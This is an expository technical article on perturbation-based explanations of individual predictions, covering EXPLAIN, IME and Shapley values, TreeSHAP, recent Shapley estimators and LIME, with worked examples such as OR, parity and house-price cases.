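# Perturbation-Based Explanations of Individual Predictions and the Axioms Used to Judge Them

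## What does it mean to explain a prediction by changing its inputs?

A prediction model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a number, such as the probability that a patient has influenza or the sale price of a house. The items in the description, such as the patient's temperature or the house's floor area, are called features. A model with d features takes a list of d values, and the list whose prediction we want to understand is called the instance, written x = (x1, …, xd). Machine learning produces such functions by fitting them to past data. The most accurate ones, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees, tend to be so complex that even a person with full access to their internals could not say why one patient got a high score.

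To explain a prediction by perturbation, an analyst changes the model's inputs, records how the output changes, and attributes that change to the altered features. This doesn't require examining the model's internals. The result is usually one number per feature, called an attribution, which is positive if the feature's value raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it.

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives an example of such a list, using passenger records from the Titanic. About 32% of the passengers survived. For one adult woman travelling third class, a model put the chance of survival at 67%. Her sex accounts for the whole increase, while her third-class ticket lowers the estimate and her being an adult lowers it slightly. The model is naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent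 of one another within each class, and taking the logarithm of its equation gives the attributions directly. Most models have no equation that separates by feature in this way, so a perturbation method has to produce the same kind of list using only the model's inputs and outputs.

Perturbation methods need only the model's outputs for inputs the analyst chooses. This makes them model-agnostic, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe as treating the original model as a black box. Štrumbelj and Kononenko argue that this is useful in practice. When a hospital or a bank replaces a model with a better one of a different type, its staff can keep the explanations they have learned to read, and they can compare how two quite different models treat the same person. Gradient methods, the main alternative, take the derivative of the output with respect to each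 feature at x. They therefore measure the effect of a vanishingly small change and require a model with usable derivatives, which a decision tree does not have. Perturbation methods instead make finite changes, such as deleting a word or replacing one age with another.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use "attribution" only for splitting a single prediction into contributions from each feature, which they count as one of several kinds of explanation. Other kinds include showing a user similar past cases and identifying the smallest change that would have reversed the decision.

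An explanation of one prediction also describes much less than an explanation of the whole model, though people often combine the former to produce the latter. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, sums the explanations of many instances but keeps positive and negative contributions separate. If a feature value added 0.3 to the probability of a class in half of the instances and subtracted 0.3 in the other half, a plain sum would be zero, the same as for a feature the model ignores. Ribeiro and colleagues instead select a few instances whose explanations together cover the features that matter most often. One can also explain the whole model without explaining single predictions, by measuring how much its accuracy over a dataset falls when a feature is missing.

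### Predictions from part of the input

Most models need all d values to return an output, so we can't simply leave out the patient's temperature and see what happens. We have to decide what the model's output without the temperature would be.

The standard device for this is the value function. For any set S of features, v(S) stands for the model's output when the analyst treats only the features in S as known. With every feature in S, v(S) is the ordinary prediction f(x). With none, it is whatever one would predict before looking at the instance, often the average prediction. The name comes from the theory of cooperative games, where v gives the worth of a group of players, and the comparison with players turns out to carry a good deal of weight in this field. Robnik-Šikonja defines the quantity as an expected prediction:

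v(S) = E[ f(X) | Xi = xi for every i in S ]

Here v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S are fixed at their values in x and the rest vary. An outsider can only submit inputs to the model and read its outputs, so they cannot compute this average exactly, and practical methods estimate it from samples. Other definitions of v(S) are also used and can give quite different numbers.

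In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) set two conditions on any definition of a model's output when features are missing. It must agree with the model when no feature is missing, and it must not depend on the values of the missing features. Some image methods violate the second condition because they "remove" a region by blurring it. A blurred mountain is still recognisable as a mountain, so Covert and colleagues conclude that these methods do not fully remove features.

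### Three choices

The main finding of Covert and colleagues is that 26 existing methods, published over about two decades in several separate literatures, all work by removing features, and that three choices specify each method.

The analyst first chooses how to remove a feature. Some methods set it to zero, others average over values from the data, and a few train a new model without the feature.

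The analyst next chooses which behaviour to explain. Most methods explain the prediction. Some explain the loss, which measures the model's error against the true answer, and these set v(S) to minus the loss so that higher values are better. The two choices can give opposite attributions when the model is wrong. A feature that strongly raised a patient's score for the wrong diagnosis gets a large positive attribution if the analyst is explaining the score, but a negative one if the analyst is explaining the loss. Averaging the loss over a whole dataset lets the same method explain the model as a whole instead of a single prediction.

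The last choice is how to summarise the values v(S). With d features there are 2^d sets S, over a million for d = 20, which is too many to report individually. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a shorter version of the same work, gives the formulas. One can remove a single feature i from the full set and record the drop, v(all) − v(all but i), or add it to the empty set and record the change, v(i alone) − v(none). RISE, a method for images, takes the mean of v(S) over random sets that contain the feature. The Shapley value, the most popular summary among the 26 methods, averages the change in v when feature i joins, over all the orders in which the features could be added. Other methods fit a simple additive model to v, or return a small set of important features without scores.

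A toy case shows how much rides on these choices. Let a bank's model output 1 (grant the loan) if the applicant has both a steady income and a clean repayment record, and 0 otherwise. The applicant has both, so f(x) = 1. Suppose first that the analyst replaces a missing feature by "yes" and "no" with equal weight and averages. Then v(none) = 1/4, v(income) = v(record) = 1/2 and v(both) = 1. Suppose instead that a missing feature counts as "no". Then v is 0 for every set except the full one, where it is 1. The two features play identical parts, so each gets the same attribution:

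| Summary | Missing feature averaged over yes and no | Missing feature set to "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature from the full set | 1/2 | 1 |
| Add one feature to the empty set | 1/4 | 0 |
| Mean of v(S) over sets containing the feature | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 3/8 | 1/2 |

The attribution for steady income ranges from 0 to 1, even though the model, the applicant and the decision stay the same. Each value is the correct answer to a slightly different question, and a user who sees only the value cannot tell which question it answers.

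The three choices are independent, so any way of removing features can be combined with any behaviour and any summary. Covert and colleagues used this to build and compare more than 60 new methods by recombining the parts of old ones. Separating the choices also makes existing methods much easier to tell apart. Occlusion, which blanks out one patch of an image at a time, differs from RISE only in the summary. Several methods that use the Shapley value differ only in how they replace the removed features. Sarpong and Commey, who classify methods somewhat differently and include gradient methods, reach a compatible conclusion: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

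Covert and colleagues trace the idea of explaining a prediction by removing inputs to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two situations are alike in every respect but one, and the outcome occurs in only one of them, that difference is at least part of the cause. The method depends on nothing else having changed, which is one reason the choice of replacement value gets so much attention.

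### A correct explanation of a wrong prediction

These methods explain the model, which may be wrong about the world. Robnik-Šikonja states as a principle that the correctness of an explanation does not depend on whether the prediction is correct.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal. They then showed ten of its predictions to graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Two of the ten were wrong, including a husky in snow labelled as a wolf. The explanation of that error highlighted the snow, which is useless for describing the animal but accurately shows what the classifier used. Before seeing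 any explanations, 10 of the 27 students said they trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students answered the same questions both times, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the shift, though hardly most of it.

The reverse case is more worrying because nothing prompts anyone to investigate. Another of their classifiers sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out messages right. Explanations of its predictions gave weight to words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%.

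Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what the model does, whether or not what the model has learned is true. A poor model can therefore have a perfectly faithful explanation. The literature does not always distinguish faithfulness from the truth of what the model has learned. Robnik-Šikonja also reports that more accurate models give better explanations, which seems to conflict with the principle above. The two claims are compatible if "better" means closer to the true rule behind the data, which researchers can check only on artificial data where they know the rule.

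### Where the methods came from

Štrumbelj and Kononenko surveyed the field for their 2010 paper and found only two earlier methods that could explain a single prediction of any classifier. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had published one, now called EXPLAIN, in 2008, and Lemaire and colleagues had published the other the same year. Both methods compare the prediction with its average when a single feature varies. In 2009 Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja extended the approach from single features to every combination of features, but their method required retraining the model for each combination. The 2010 paper introduced IME, which removes the need for retraining and uses sampling to make the attributions practical to compute. It also proved that these attributions are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley had introduced for games in 1953. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME,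 which fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near one instance. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and showed that LIME, the earlier Shapley methods and two techniques for neural networks all produce explanations of the same additive form. By 2018 the approach was settled enough for a survey chapter under its own name, *Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models* (Robnik-Sikonja and Bohanec, 2018).

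### Two uses of the word "axiom"

Many different numbers are defensible for one prediction, so researchers have looked for principles to choose between them. They usually call these principles axioms, and they use the word in two ways.

In the older use, an axiom is a premise in a proof that only one rule for dividing credit has all the properties a fair rule should have. Štrumbelj and Kononenko take four such properties from game theory. Efficiency requires the attributions to sum to v(all features) − v(no features). The dummy axiom requires a feature that never changes v to get zero. The other two concern sums of games and features with equal effects. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee argue in the same way from three properties of their own. In the loan example, the Shapley value is the only row of the table that satisfies efficiency in both columns (3/8 + 3/8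 = 1 − 1/4, and 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 − 0). The mean used by RISE fails the dummy axiom too, because under the averaging rule a third feature that the bank's model ignored would get 9/16. Proving uniqueness requires no experiments, and the result holds for every model and every instance. Anyone who rejects it has to dispute a premise or the choice of v.

The second use is more like testing a product against a specification. In the master's thesis *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, Honegger (2018) complains that there are agreed measures of quality for classifiers but none for explanations of them, which are mostly evaluated with questionnaires. Honegger therefore states what consistent explanations must look like (identical objects, for instance, must have identical explanations), generates explanations with LIME and SHAP for real datasets, and checks whether they comply.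 The results apply to those particular explanations and could differ with another dataset, another model or different settings of the same software.

The distinction is easy to lose because a single axiom can serve in both roles. The exact Shapley value provably satisfies efficiency. But the early sampling methods, as Lundberg and Lee describe them, estimate each feature's share separately, and each estimate has its own error. The estimates will add up to roughly the right total, and one can only find out how close they come by adding them up.

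## How do removing one feature and removing every combination differ?

EXPLAIN and IME both start from the model's expected output when only some of the features are known. For a model with d features, EXPLAIN compares the full set with the d sets that each lack one feature, while IME uses all 2^d sets. The two methods give the same attributions if the model adds up the effects of its features and both methods replace missing values in the same way. Their attributions diverge when the effect of one feature depends on another. With 20 features, EXPLAIN may need about a hundred calls to the model, while IME may need tens of thousands because it considers every combination.

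### Removing one feature

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model assigns to class y for the instance x. EXPLAIN's attribution for feature i is

p(y|x) − p(y|x without i)

where p(y|x without i) is the prediction when the value of feature i is unknown. Robnik-Šikonja approximates it by putting each possible value of the feature into the instance in turn, leaving the other features unchanged, and averaging the predictions. Each value a counts in proportion to its frequency in the training data:

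p(y|x without i) ≈ Σ p(Xi = a) · p(y | x with xi replaced by a), summed over all values a

Suppose a model gives a coughing patient a 0.7 probability of influenza and would give 0.2 if the same patient had no cough. If one patient in five coughs, the average prediction without knowing about the cough is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30, so the cough gets a credit of 0.40. If four in five cough, the average is 0.60 and the cough gets only 0.10, although the model and the patient are the same. A common value gets little credit because it already has most of the weight in the average.

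Body temperature is continuous, so EXPLAIN divides the range of a numerical feature into intervals. It uses the midpoint of each interval as a replacement value, weighted by the share of the data in that interval. This is an approximation, because if the model's output jumps inside an interval, the midpoint reflects only one side of the jump. The weights also do not depend on the patient's other features (this is marginal removal), so some of the averaged predictions may be for patients who could not exist.

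EXPLAIN can express an attribution as a plain difference in probability or on either of two logarithmic scales. The weight of evidence is the change in the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), and the information variant is the change in the logarithm of p itself. If one feature raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.60 and another raises it from 0.89 to 0.99, both differences are 0.10. With logarithms to base 2, the weights of evidence are 0.58 and 3.61, while the information scores are 0.26 and 0.15, so the two logarithmic scales rank the features in opposite orders. Robnik-Šikonja's software uses the weight of evidence by default. Because a probability of exactly 1 has infinite odds, the software first applies a Laplace correction, which moves estimated probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1.

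Robnik-Šikonja illustrates the method with four binary features. The class is 1 if an odd number of the first three equal 1 and 0 otherwise, so the fourth is irrelevant. For the instance (1, 0, 1, 1), a perfect model gives class 0 a probability of 1. If any one of the first three features is unknown, that probability drops to 0.5, because the number of 1s among them is equally likely to be odd or even. The probability doesn't change if the fourth is unknown, so the attributions are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

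EXPLAIN identifies the right features here, whereas adding each feature alone to an empty set would miss them, because knowing only one of the three leaves the probability at 0.5. But EXPLAIN's attributions add up to 1.5, while the probability rises by only 0.5, from 0.5 with no features known to 1 with all of them known.

### When either feature would be enough

The opposite error, in which removing one feature at a time makes relevant features look irrelevant, is more serious. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of "1 OR 1", which equals 1. If the first value is hidden, "something OR 1" still equals 1, so the first value seems irrelevant. The second value seems irrelevant for the same reason, which leaves nothing to explain the answer.

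Let the model output x1 OR x2, let the instance be (1, 1), and let each feature independently be 0 or 1 with equal probability. With neither feature known, the expected output is 3/4, because three of the four combinations give 1. Once either feature is known to be 1, the output is certain to be 1. EXPLAIN therefore compares 1 with 1 for each feature and returns 0 for both, which leaves the rise from 3/4 to 1 unexplained.

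A zero from EXPLAIN can therefore mean either that the model ignores the feature or that another feature is enough to keep the prediction the same when this one is hidden. Real models can come close to the second case. When a random forest (an average over many decision trees) classifies an animal as a bird, Štrumbelj and Kononenko attribute the prediction partly to its feathers, its two legs, and its lack of teeth and hair. Hiding the feathers alone may barely change such a prediction.

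Changing the scale helps in some cases. Suppose a spam filter gives its verdict a probability of 99.99%, which drops to 99% if either of two informative words is unknown. A reader would overlook the difference in probability, about 0.01, but the odds fall from 9,999 to 99, a weight of evidence of 6.7. In the pure OR case, the probability does not change at all, so the difference is zero on any scale.

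### Averaging over every combination

The Shapley value, which the four fairness axioms single out, avoids the problem by also asking what each feature adds when others are missing. For feature i it is

φi = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S with i) − v(S) ), summed over all sets S that do not contain i

where |S| is the number of features in S. The difference in round brackets is the marginal contribution of feature i to S. The fraction in square brackets is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The weights for each size of S add up to 1/d, so the case where i comes first counts as much as the case where it comes last.

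Two features have only two possible orders. In the OR example, x1 raises the expected output by 1/4 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, for an average of 1/8. By symmetry x2 also gets 1/8, and the two attributions add up to 1 − 3/4, as efficiency requires. In the parity example, a relevant feature changes v only if the other two relevant features are already known. It comes last among the three in a third of all orders and then adds 0.5, so it gets 1/6. The attributions are 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 0, which add up to the 0.5 to be explained.

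| Example | Change to explain | Removing one feature | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of three features | 1/2 | 1/2 each, sum 3/2 | 1/6 each, sum 1/2 |
| x1 OR x2 at (1, 1) | 1/4 | 0 each, sum 0 | 1/8 each, sum 1/4 |

The definition of interactions that Štrumbelj and Kononenko use to derive IME also shows how it differs from EXPLAIN. The interaction I(W) of a set of features W is what the set adds to the prediction beyond what its smaller subsets already add. In the OR example, each feature alone has an interaction of 1/4. Together they add only 1/4, not 1/2, so the interaction of the pair is −1/4. Removing feature i from the full set removes every interaction that includes i. EXPLAIN therefore assigns the whole of each such I(W) to i, and the whole of it again to each other member of W. The Shapley value instead divides each I(W) equally among the members of W.

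For the OR, this gives each feature 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 under EXPLAIN and 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8 under the Shapley value. The parity example has one interaction, worth 1/2. EXPLAIN credits the full 1/2 to each of the three features, while the Shapley value divides it equally among them. The two methods agree when no features interact.

A feature can affect the output and still have a Shapley value of zero, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's conclusion that the axioms ensure that any effect of a feature shows up in its attribution is therefore too strong. The dummy axiom guarantees that a feature that never changes v gets zero, but not the converse. Let a model with two coin features output 2/3 at (1, 1), 0 at (1, 0), 1/3 at (0, 1) and 1 at (0, 0). For the instance (1, 1), learning x1 first lowers the expected output from 1/2 to 1/3, and learning it second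 raises the output from 1/2 to 2/3. The Shapley value of x1 is zero, yet changing x1 changes the output whatever the value of x2. Such cases are somewhat contrived, whereas EXPLAIN fails even on a simple OR.

It is less clear how often the difference matters in practice. Robnik-Šikonja reports that the two methods mostly give similar explanations on real problems, and suggests that models rarely contain redundant features of equal strength because learning algorithms keep the stronger one. He bases this on experience and gives no figures. He advises running both methods on a sample of instances and using EXPLAIN if they agree. He still warns in the documentation for his software, *ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Sikonja, 2018), that EXPLAIN may miss whatever the model expresses redundantly.

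### IME's sampling algorithm

The number of sets S is not the only obstacle to exact Shapley values. Computing v(S) for even one set means averaging over all possible values of the missing features. IME deals with both problems at once by sampling. To estimate the attribution of feature i for the instance x, it repeats these steps m times:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Draw a random instance y.
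3. Build one input that takes its values from x for feature i and all features before it in the order, and from y for the rest.
4. Build a second input that is the same except that feature i also takes its value from y.
5. Call the model on both inputs and record the first output minus the second.

The estimate is the mean of the m differences. In the 2010 paper, y is drawn uniformly from all possible combinations of feature values. Drawing a row of the dataset instead gives common values more weight. Robnik-Šikonja's software draws y from a generator fitted to the data.

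In the OR example, a draw for x1 gives a difference of 1 only if x1 comes first in the order and y is (0, 0). This happens with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and every other draw gives 0, so the mean tends to 1/8, the correct value. An irrelevant feature gets 0 in every draw, so IME gives it exactly zero for any number of samples.

The other attributions carry sampling error. If the differences have standard deviation σ, the standard error of their mean is σ/√m. To be within a margin e of the true value with 95% confidence, one needs about

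m = 1.96² σ² / e²

samples. With σ = 0.2 and a margin of 0.01 this comes to about 1,540 samples per feature. For 20 features that is more than 61,000 model calls, since each sample takes two. Halving the margin quadruples the cost.

The value of m depends on the shape of the model's function, through σ, but the number of features does not appear in the formula. For x1 in the OR example, σ is 0.33, and the same margin takes 4,200 samples. In the parity example, flipping a relevant feature always reverses the answer, so σ is 0.69 and the feature needs about 18,100 samples. Because a difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1 in size, Štrumbelj and Kononenko bound the worst case at roughly 65,000 samples per feature for a margin of 0.01 with 99% confidence.

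They measured the variances of eight types of model on 23 datasets and found them well below that bound. The hardest explanations came from Monks2, a small artificial problem whose class is 1 if exactly two of six features equal 1. The Arrhythmia dataset has 279 features, but most of them have so little influence that, if the samples are allotted well, it needs only about a sixth as many in total as Monks2. The method was still too slow on Arrhythmia because each call to the model took so long. Explaining one prediction of a boosted naive Bayes model took over an hour on a 2009 laptop, while most other explanations took less than a minute.

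Users rarely ask for such precision. The default settings in Robnik-Šikonja's package allow the error to exceed 0.05 with probability 0.05. Meeting that tolerance takes about 60 samples when σ = 0.2, and an attribution of 0.03 is then indistinguishable from zero.

Permutation sampling also uses random orders, but it gets a difference for every feature from d + 1 model calls, while IME's procedure needs 2d. For each order, it starts from y, switches the features to their values in x one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in output after its switch. These changes add up to f(x) − f(y), so the attributions add up exactly to f(x) minus the average output for the sampled instances. *PolySHAP* (2026) counts permutation sampling among the particularly effective sampling methods.

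### Do better models get better explanations?

Štrumbelj and Kononenko noticed that a model which has learned little needs few samples, because its output hardly varies. In their 2008 paper on EXPLAIN, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had already examined how the quality of an explanation depends on how well the model has learned. They used artificial datasets built for testing explanations, where the rule that assigns the classes is known, so the attributions a perfect model would receive can be worked out and compared with those that trained models of various kinds receive. This comparison is the basis for Robnik-Šikonja's claim that more accurate models get better explanations.

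In these examples from the 2010 experiments with IME, each explanation is faithful to its model, and any error is the model's own. In the first Monks problem, the class is 1 if features 1 and 2 are equal or feature 5 is 1. Naive Bayes treats features separately, so it cannot represent the equality. It misclassifies an instance whose class depends on the equality, and its explanation does not show the importance of features 1 and 2. Boosted decision trees learn the equality, and their explanation shows it. Logistic regression cannot learn an exclusive-or, so the relevant features get attributions near zero. A support vector machine trained on purely random classes gets sizeable attributions for patterns that exist only in its training sample.

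The finding follows almost directly from the design, because a model can hardly be accurate on these datasets without following the rule. On real data, a model can become accurate in other ways, such as by using the header words that helped the newsgroup classifier. So the result gives no reason to trust that an explanation of an accurate real-world model also describes the world.

### Exact values for decision trees

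Computing Shapley values for tree-based models does not require sampling. A decision tree sends an instance through a series of tests, such as whether age is above 40, until it reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. Ensembles such as random forests and XGBoost add up the outputs of many trees. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so one can compute them separately for each tree, or even each leaf, and add the results.

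*QuadraSHAP* (2026) explains why the problem is easy for one leaf. The leaf contributes its prediction multiplied by one factor for each feature tested on the path to it. If the feature is known, the factor is 1 when x passes the tests and 0 when it fails them. If the feature is unknown, the factor is the share of training cases that took that branch. Features not tested on the path don't affect the leaf's contribution, so a leaf six tests deep involves at most six features, even in a model with 500.

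A tree for the OR function can test x1 first, end in a leaf with value 1 if x1 = 1, and otherwise test x2. For the instance (1, 1) with fair coins, the leaf for x1 = 1 contributes 1/2 while x1 is unknown and 1 once it is known, so x1 gets 1/2 from this leaf. The leaf for x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 contributes 1/4 when neither feature is known, 1/2 when only x2 is known, and 0 whenever x1 is known, because the instance has x1 = 1. This leaf's Shapley values are −3/8 for x1 and 1/8 for x2. The remaining leaf has value 0 and contributes nothing. Adding the contributions from all the leaves gives 1/8 for each feature, as before.

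*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which does this for all sets S in one pass down the tree. At each branch it records the proportion of all possible sets that would reach that point, with a separate record for each set size because the Shapley weights depend on size. The running time is proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the depth. Working through every set takes time proportional to TLM2^M for M features, according to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). With 30 features and trees of depth 5, the second expression is over a billion times the first.

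The result is exact for a particular v, but that v depends on how the tree is arranged because it averages by the shares of training cases. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that two trees that compute the same function can get different explanations. Suppose 40% of the training cases have (x1, x2) = (1, 1), 40% have (0, 0), 10% have (1, 0) and 10% have (0, 1). For the OR of x1 and x2 at (1, 0), the attributions are 0.45 for x1 and −0.05 for x2 if the tree tests x1 first, but 0.60 and −0.20 if an equivalent tree tests x2 first. Both pairs add up to 0.40, so checking efficiency would not reveal the problem.

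The usual alternative fills in the unknown features from a set of background rows, so the arrangement of the tree doesn't affect the result. It used to be slow because every instance had to be compared with every background row. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) removes most of that work. At a given leaf, a background row affects the result only through which tests on the path it passes, so one can count the rows with each pattern once and reuse the counts for every instance. For trees of fixed size, the time then grows with the number of instances plus the number of background rows, rather than their product. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) extends the method to deep trees, where the number of possible patterns becomes the obstacle. Even so, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* describes the version that depends on the tree's arrangement as the most widely used, because it takes little computation.

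### What recent estimators gain

Neural networks and most other models have no such structure, so the aim is to get more accuracy from a fixed number of evaluations of v. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that many estimators that look different have the same leading error term. That term depends on which sets S the method tends to sample and on how well some simpler function approximates v, and an estimator can improve on either.

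*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) improves the approximation by fitting a simpler function g, such as an ensemble of trees, to the values of v on a sample of sets. The Shapley values of g can be computed exactly and quickly. Since the Shapley values of a sum of functions are the sums of their Shapley values, those of v equal those of g plus those of the remainder v − g, and only the remainder needs sampling. When g fits well, the remainder is small and so is the sampling error, but the correction still moves the estimate towards the right answer when the fit is poor. The estimate is unbiased only if the correction uses different sets from those used to fit g.

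Across eight datasets, they report errors up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling, up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP, which obtains Shapley values from a weighted linear regression, and up to 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP, a refinement of KernelSHAP. They plot squared errors, and the squared error of plain sampling halves when the number of samples doubles, so plain sampling would need roughly eleven times as many samples to match the largest reduction. With few samples, the advantage disappears and KernelSHAP does better, because the trees have too little training data.

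Practitioners had also found that estimates improve if, whenever they evaluate a set S, they evaluate its complement, the features not in S. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any v splits into an even part, which has the same value for a set and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite values for them. The even part has no effect on the Shapley value. If feature i joins the set S in one order of the features, then in the reverse order it joins the complement of S ∪ {i}. For an even function, these two marginal contributions are equal and opposite, so they cancel. Sampling sets in complementary pairs therefore removes the even part from the estimation problem.

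Their own estimator, OddSHAP, uses trees to find the combinations of features that matter and then fits only odd terms. They compared it with other methods at about 100 evaluations per feature. Dividing the mean squared error of permutation sampling by that of each method gives the following factors, where higher is better:

| Dataset (number of features) | LeverageSHAP | Tree fit with correction | OddSHAP |
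|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (14) | 8 | 20 | 13 |
| Estate (15) | 16 | 410 | 10,000 |
| Cancer (30) | 3 | 0.4 | 26 |
| NHANES (79) | 6 | 15 | 60 |
| Crime (101) | 4 | 5 | 21 |

The factor of 10,000 is an outlier. OddSHAP's median gain across all eight datasets in the comparison is a factor of about 24. The tree fit with correction, Witter and colleagues' method, does worse than plain permutation sampling on the Cancer data.

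The results on the larger datasets call for some caution. Measuring an error requires the true Shapley values, and enumerating 2^101 sets is infeasible, so the test models must have a structure that permits exact calculation, as trees do. An estimator that fits trees may approximate such models more easily than it would a neural network.

The regression-based estimators also lack IME's simple formula for the standard error. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) addresses this for KernelSHAP with a method that never samples the same set twice and estimates uncertainty by resampling from the sets already drawn. The method is about as accurate as existing software, so its advantage is the uncertainty estimate.

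These comparisons are in evaluations of v, while IME's sample sizes are in calls to the model. The two counts are the same if a missing feature always takes one fixed value. If v(S) is an average over 100 background rows, each evaluation requires 100 calls, so a budget of 100 evaluations per feature becomes 10,000 calls per feature. IME avoids this averaging by drawing a new instance with each new order.

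## What does a simple model fitted to perturbed samples explain?

EXPLAIN and IME compute attributions directly, as differences between average outputs. LIME instead fits a simple surrogate model to the complex model's outputs for many perturbed copies of the instance, and reports the surrogate's coefficients as the attributions. Each coefficient is also a difference between average outputs, and the settings of the fit determine which outputs are averaged.

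### LIME step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an instance x as the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

The first term measures how badly g fits the model f near x, and the second penalises complicated surrogates. The surrogate takes simplified inputs z′ made of 0s and 1s, where 1 means that a component of the instance is intact. For a linear surrogate, the first term is a weighted sum of squared errors over the perturbed inputs z:

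L = Σ πx(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

The weights come from an exponential kernel, πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), so they fall as the distance D between x and z grows. The kernel width σ sets how fast they fall.

A number such as floor area cannot simply be present or absent, so LIME's software for tabular data first cuts each numerical feature into ranges. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the default procedure:

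1. Divide each feature into four bins at the quartiles of a training set, so that each bin holds a quarter of the data.
2. Create 5,000 new instances. For each feature, pick one of the four bins with equal probability, then draw a value from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of that bin.
3. Call the model on every new instance.
4. Recode each new instance as 0s and 1s, with a 1 for every feature that falls in the same bin as in x.
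5. Give each new instance the weight exp(−k / (2ν²)), where k is the number of 0s and ν is the kernel width, by default √(0.75d).
6. Fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, with a ridge penalty (a constant times the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls them towards zero).
7. Show the user the largest coefficients, each with its bin.

The default penalty constant is 1, which is too small to matter beside a sum of 5,000 squared errors. Garreau and von Luxburg see an effect only when they raise it to about 1,000. Ribeiro and colleagues instead limit complexity by choosing K features with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitting the model on those K features without a penalty. With 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took them under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining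 one from an image network took about ten minutes.

### What a coefficient measures

Garreau and von Luxburg derive the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. Because LIME draws the features independently and the weights multiply across features, the limit for feature j's coefficient is the weighted average output when feature j falls in the same bin as in x, minus the weighted average output when it falls in one of the other three bins.

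Suppose a model adds €2,000 to a house's price for every square metre, and the floor areas in the training data are spread evenly from 50 to 150 m². The four bins have midpoints of 62.5, 87.5, 112.5 and 137.5 m². A 99 m² house falls in the second bin, whose midpoint is 16.7 m² below the average of the other three, so floor area gets a coefficient of about −€33,000. A 101 m² house falls in the third bin and gets about +€33,000. A 76 m² house is also in the second bin, so it gets the same explanation as the 99 m² house, apart from sampling noise. The Shapley value with marginal removal is the slope times the floor area's difference from the mean of 100 m², which gives −€2,000, +€2,000 and −€48,000 for the houses of 99, 101 and 76 m².

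With five bins instead of four, the houses of 99 and 101 m² both fall in the middle bin. The midpoint of that bin equals the average of the other bins' midpoints, so the coefficient is zero however much the predicted price rises per square metre. Garreau and von Luxburg show this on a linear model with ten features, where going from four bins to five brings all ten coefficients close to zero for a centrally placed instance.

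In this analysis, a feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise, and the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. But the coefficients don't satisfy efficiency, because the surrogate gives the same value to every point in a combination of bins, while the model's output usually varies among those points.

### Why the kernel width changes the answer

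The width determines what happens to the other features while LIME compares the bins of feature j. After weighting, each of the others lies in x's bin with probability

q = 1 / (1 + 3·exp(−1 / (2ν²)))

A very wide kernel gives q = 1/4, so the other features vary over their whole range. As the kernel narrows, q approaches 1 and the other features stay where they are in x. The width makes no difference if the model adds up the effects of its features, because the other features then have no influence on the comparison. If features interact, changing the width can change the sign of the comparison.

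Suppose a model predicts crop yield from rainfall and temperature. Rainfall in the top quarter raises the predicted yield by 3 tonnes per hectare if the temperature is also in the top quarter, and lowers it by 2 otherwise. For a hot, wet field, the rainfall coefficient is 3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2, where q is the weighted share of perturbed samples with temperature in the top quarter. With two features the default kernel width is 1.2, which gives q = 0.32 and a coefficient of −0.4. At a width of 0.5, q is 0.71 and the coefficient is +1.6. The positive sign correctly describes what the rain did in this field, because the field's temperature is high. Garreau and von Luxburg found such a reversal in a model trained on real data about wine.

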